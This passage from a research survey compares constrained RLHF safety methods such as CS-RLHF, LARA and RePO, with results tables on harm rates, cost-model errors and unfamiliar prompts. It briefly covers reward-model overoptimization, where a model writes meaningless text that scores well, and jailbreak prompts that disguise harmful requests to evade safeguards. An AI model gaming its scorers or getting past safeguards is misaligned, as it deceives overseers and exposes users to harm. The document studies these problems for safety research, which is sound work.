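| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

The figures are averages over three seeds, and several of the HarmBench differences are within the variation between seeds. The equal-weights version, which compares whole distributions most literally, did no better than Safe RLHF, so the advantage seems to come from extra weight on high costs. The CVaR version reduced the cost of the worst responses, but it had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and lost to it more often on helpfulness.

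### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the multiplier update. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

E[R] − λ·max(0, E[C] − d)

with a fixed λ. The formula looks like RePO's, but RePO takes the positive part of each response's cost, while CS-RLHF takes the positive part only after averaging. Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety in expectation and not for each sample.

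In the two-action task from earlier sections, a fixed weight on the whole cost makes the agent always safe, always risky or indifferent. With the fixed penalty, however, any λ above 0.01 makes it optimal to take the risky action in exactly 25% of episodes, because cost up to the limit is not penalized and the penalty on cost beyond it exceeds the reward gained. The designer therefore doesn't have to find an exact value for λ, as long as it is large enough.

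Pandit and colleagues prove that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most e if λ is at least R_max/e, where R_max is a bound on the absolute value of the reward. This condition is too weak if rewards can be negative, because a policy that exceeds the limit can then earn up to 2·R_max more than the best feasible policy. λ must therefore be at least 2·R_max/e, which is 2,000 when R_max = 10 and e = 0.01. The experiments use a moderate λ chosen by trial, without reference to R_max, so the guarantee does not cover the trained models. The guarantee also assumes an exactly optimal policy.

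The new cost model may matter more than the penalty. Its scores range from 0 to 1, so safe responses no longer receive negative costs. By Markov's inequality, limiting the average score to 0.05 then ensures that at most 10% of responses score 0.5 or more.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, evaluators judged CS-RLHF's response less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times. CS-RLHF's lead over SACPO was smaller, at 554 to 509. Pandit and colleagues also tested 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. They counted 106 safe responses from CS-RLHF and 22 from Safe RLHF, but they scored the responses with their own cost model, which they had also used to train CS-RLHF.

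### Choosing among responses from a frozen model

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the limit on average harm without fine-tuning. In the simplest form of its method, LARA, a frozen model generates N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc, where r and c are the response's reward and cost. A small set of calibration prompts determines λ.

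The calibration relies on the KL penalty. For a given λ, the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(response)·exp((r − λc)/β),

where π_ref is its probability under the frozen model. This policy is unique, and its average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the smallest λ that meets the limit. The KL penalty breaks ties here in the same way as the entropy bonus described earlier.

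The result has the same weakness as Safe RLHF. Suppose the frozen model is equally likely to write a harmful answer, with reward 2 and cost 5, or a refusal, with reward 0 and cost −10. With β = 1 and a limit of zero, the calibrated λ is about 0.087, and the resulting policy gives the harmful answer two-thirds of the time.

Chittepu and colleagues interpret λ as exactly enforcing the average-cost limit when the system chooses among complete responses, but only as a heuristic when it steers the model token by token. Even with complete responses, enforcement is only approximate for a finite number of candidates N, and λ has no effect when N = 1 because there is nothing to choose from. In their experiments, however, the calibrated λ was close to the smallest value that met the limit, and larger values gave up reward unnecessarily.

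On 1,024 test prompts, choosing among complete responses gave a better trade-off than the other methods that leave the model frozen, but a worse one than Safe RLHF. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scorers. Alternatively, a higher λ may have lowered the cost model's score more than it lowered the harm.

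### Errors in the cost model

All these guarantees concern the cost model's score. If the cost model wrongly gives a harmful response a score of −10, a limit on the average score misses that harm and also leaves room for two other responses with scores of 5. Fine-tuning also favors responses that the cost model scores too low, as discussed earlier.

Pandit and colleagues compared their cost model with Safe RLHF's on responses to 1,000 prompts, which human experts also reviewed.

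| Responses written by | Cost model | Passed as safe | Of these, safe by human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF's | 786 | 714 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 230 | 217 |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF's | 898 | 842 |

The older cost model wrongly flagged at least 628 of Safe RLHF's own responses. It also flagged advice to call a locksmith, given in answer to a novelist's question about picking a lock. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the model reacts to keywords. Its accuracy here is much worse than the 84.5% to 95.6% that Dai and colleagues measured on their own test data, and the choice of prompts or the way Pandit and colleagues applied the scores may partly explain the gap. The newer model makes far fewer false alarms, but 6% to 9% of the responses it passed were unsafe.

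Pandit and colleagues also blame the comparisons between responses. Five responses to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, so they argue that the comparisons can push a safe response's score above zero. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both responses' labels with every comparison, so it has twenty label terms for the ten comparisons, not five. The human review is better evidence of a problem than this argument.

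HC-RLHF, RAD and LARA leave out the labels and train their cost models on comparisons alone. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the fit. Comparisons therefore can't determine which score separates safe from unsafe responses, or whether a response to one prompt is more harmful than a response to a different prompt. An average over prompts depends on both. RAD measures cost relative to a reference model, which cancels an error that is the same for every prompt but not one that varies between prompts.

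Constraints can also protect against errors in the scorers. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, study the point past which higher scores from a reward model go with worse responses. They combine several reward models, constrain each score to stay within its own such point, and use Lagrange multipliers to set the weights. RePO similarly limits over-optimization of the cost model, because it stops rewarding lower costs once a response's cost reaches zero. Peng and colleagues also adjust the scales of the reward and cost terms to keep the model from writing meaningless text that scores well. HC-RLHF also states closeness to the reference model as a constraint, but enforces it with a fixed penalty.

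### Prompts unlike the training set

A limit on average harm that a model meets on its training prompts may not hold on the prompts that users send. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge how the models trained from Alpaca-7B responded to five sets of prompts. The first set comes from the same dataset as the training prompts, and the other four come from different sources.

| Prompts | Before training | Safe RLHF | SACPO | RePO |
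|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as training | 48.0% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 94.0% |
| Physical safety | 16.0% | 22.0% | 33.0% | 49.0% |
| Hateful speech | 19.8% | 42.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Controversial topics | 20.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| Malicious instructions | 15.5% | 66.3% | 61.2% | 84.7% |

With RePO, 94% of responses to familiar prompts were safe, but only 49% were safe on unfamiliar prompts about physical safety, such as a request for a reason to hold soda in one's mouth for an hour to remove plaque. The unfamiliar prompts were also harder for the starting model, which explains part of the drop. But Safe RLHF also helped less on physical safety, where it raised the share of safe responses by 6 percentage points, compared with 33 on familiar prompts.

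HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the training prompts, and the HC-RLHF paper warns that attackers may rephrase requests to avoid detection. LARA's calibration relies on the same assumption about its calibration prompts. As a precaution, Chittepu and colleagues suggest resampling the calibration prompts many times and using one of the higher resulting values of λ, but they have not analyzed how much protection this gives.

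A low average harm also offers no protection against an attacker who chooses the prompt on which the model is weakest. The methods for forecasting rare behavior described earlier address that case more directly. Safe RLHF scores one response at a time, so its constraint does not cover harm that builds up over several turns of a conversation.

### Use by leading laboratories

None of these papers documents a leading laboratory limiting average cost when training a released model. Dai and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Anthropic used red-teaming prompts in RLHF, but this is a choice of training data, not a constraint. They describe Meta's Llama 2 as needing hand-adjusted weights to balance reward and cost. The HC-RLHF paper describes Llama 2's method in one place as a heuristic combination of two reward models and in another as using the safety model as a constraint.

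The experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading systems. Laboratories do not have to publish their training methods, so they may use average-harm constraints even though there is no public evidence that they do.
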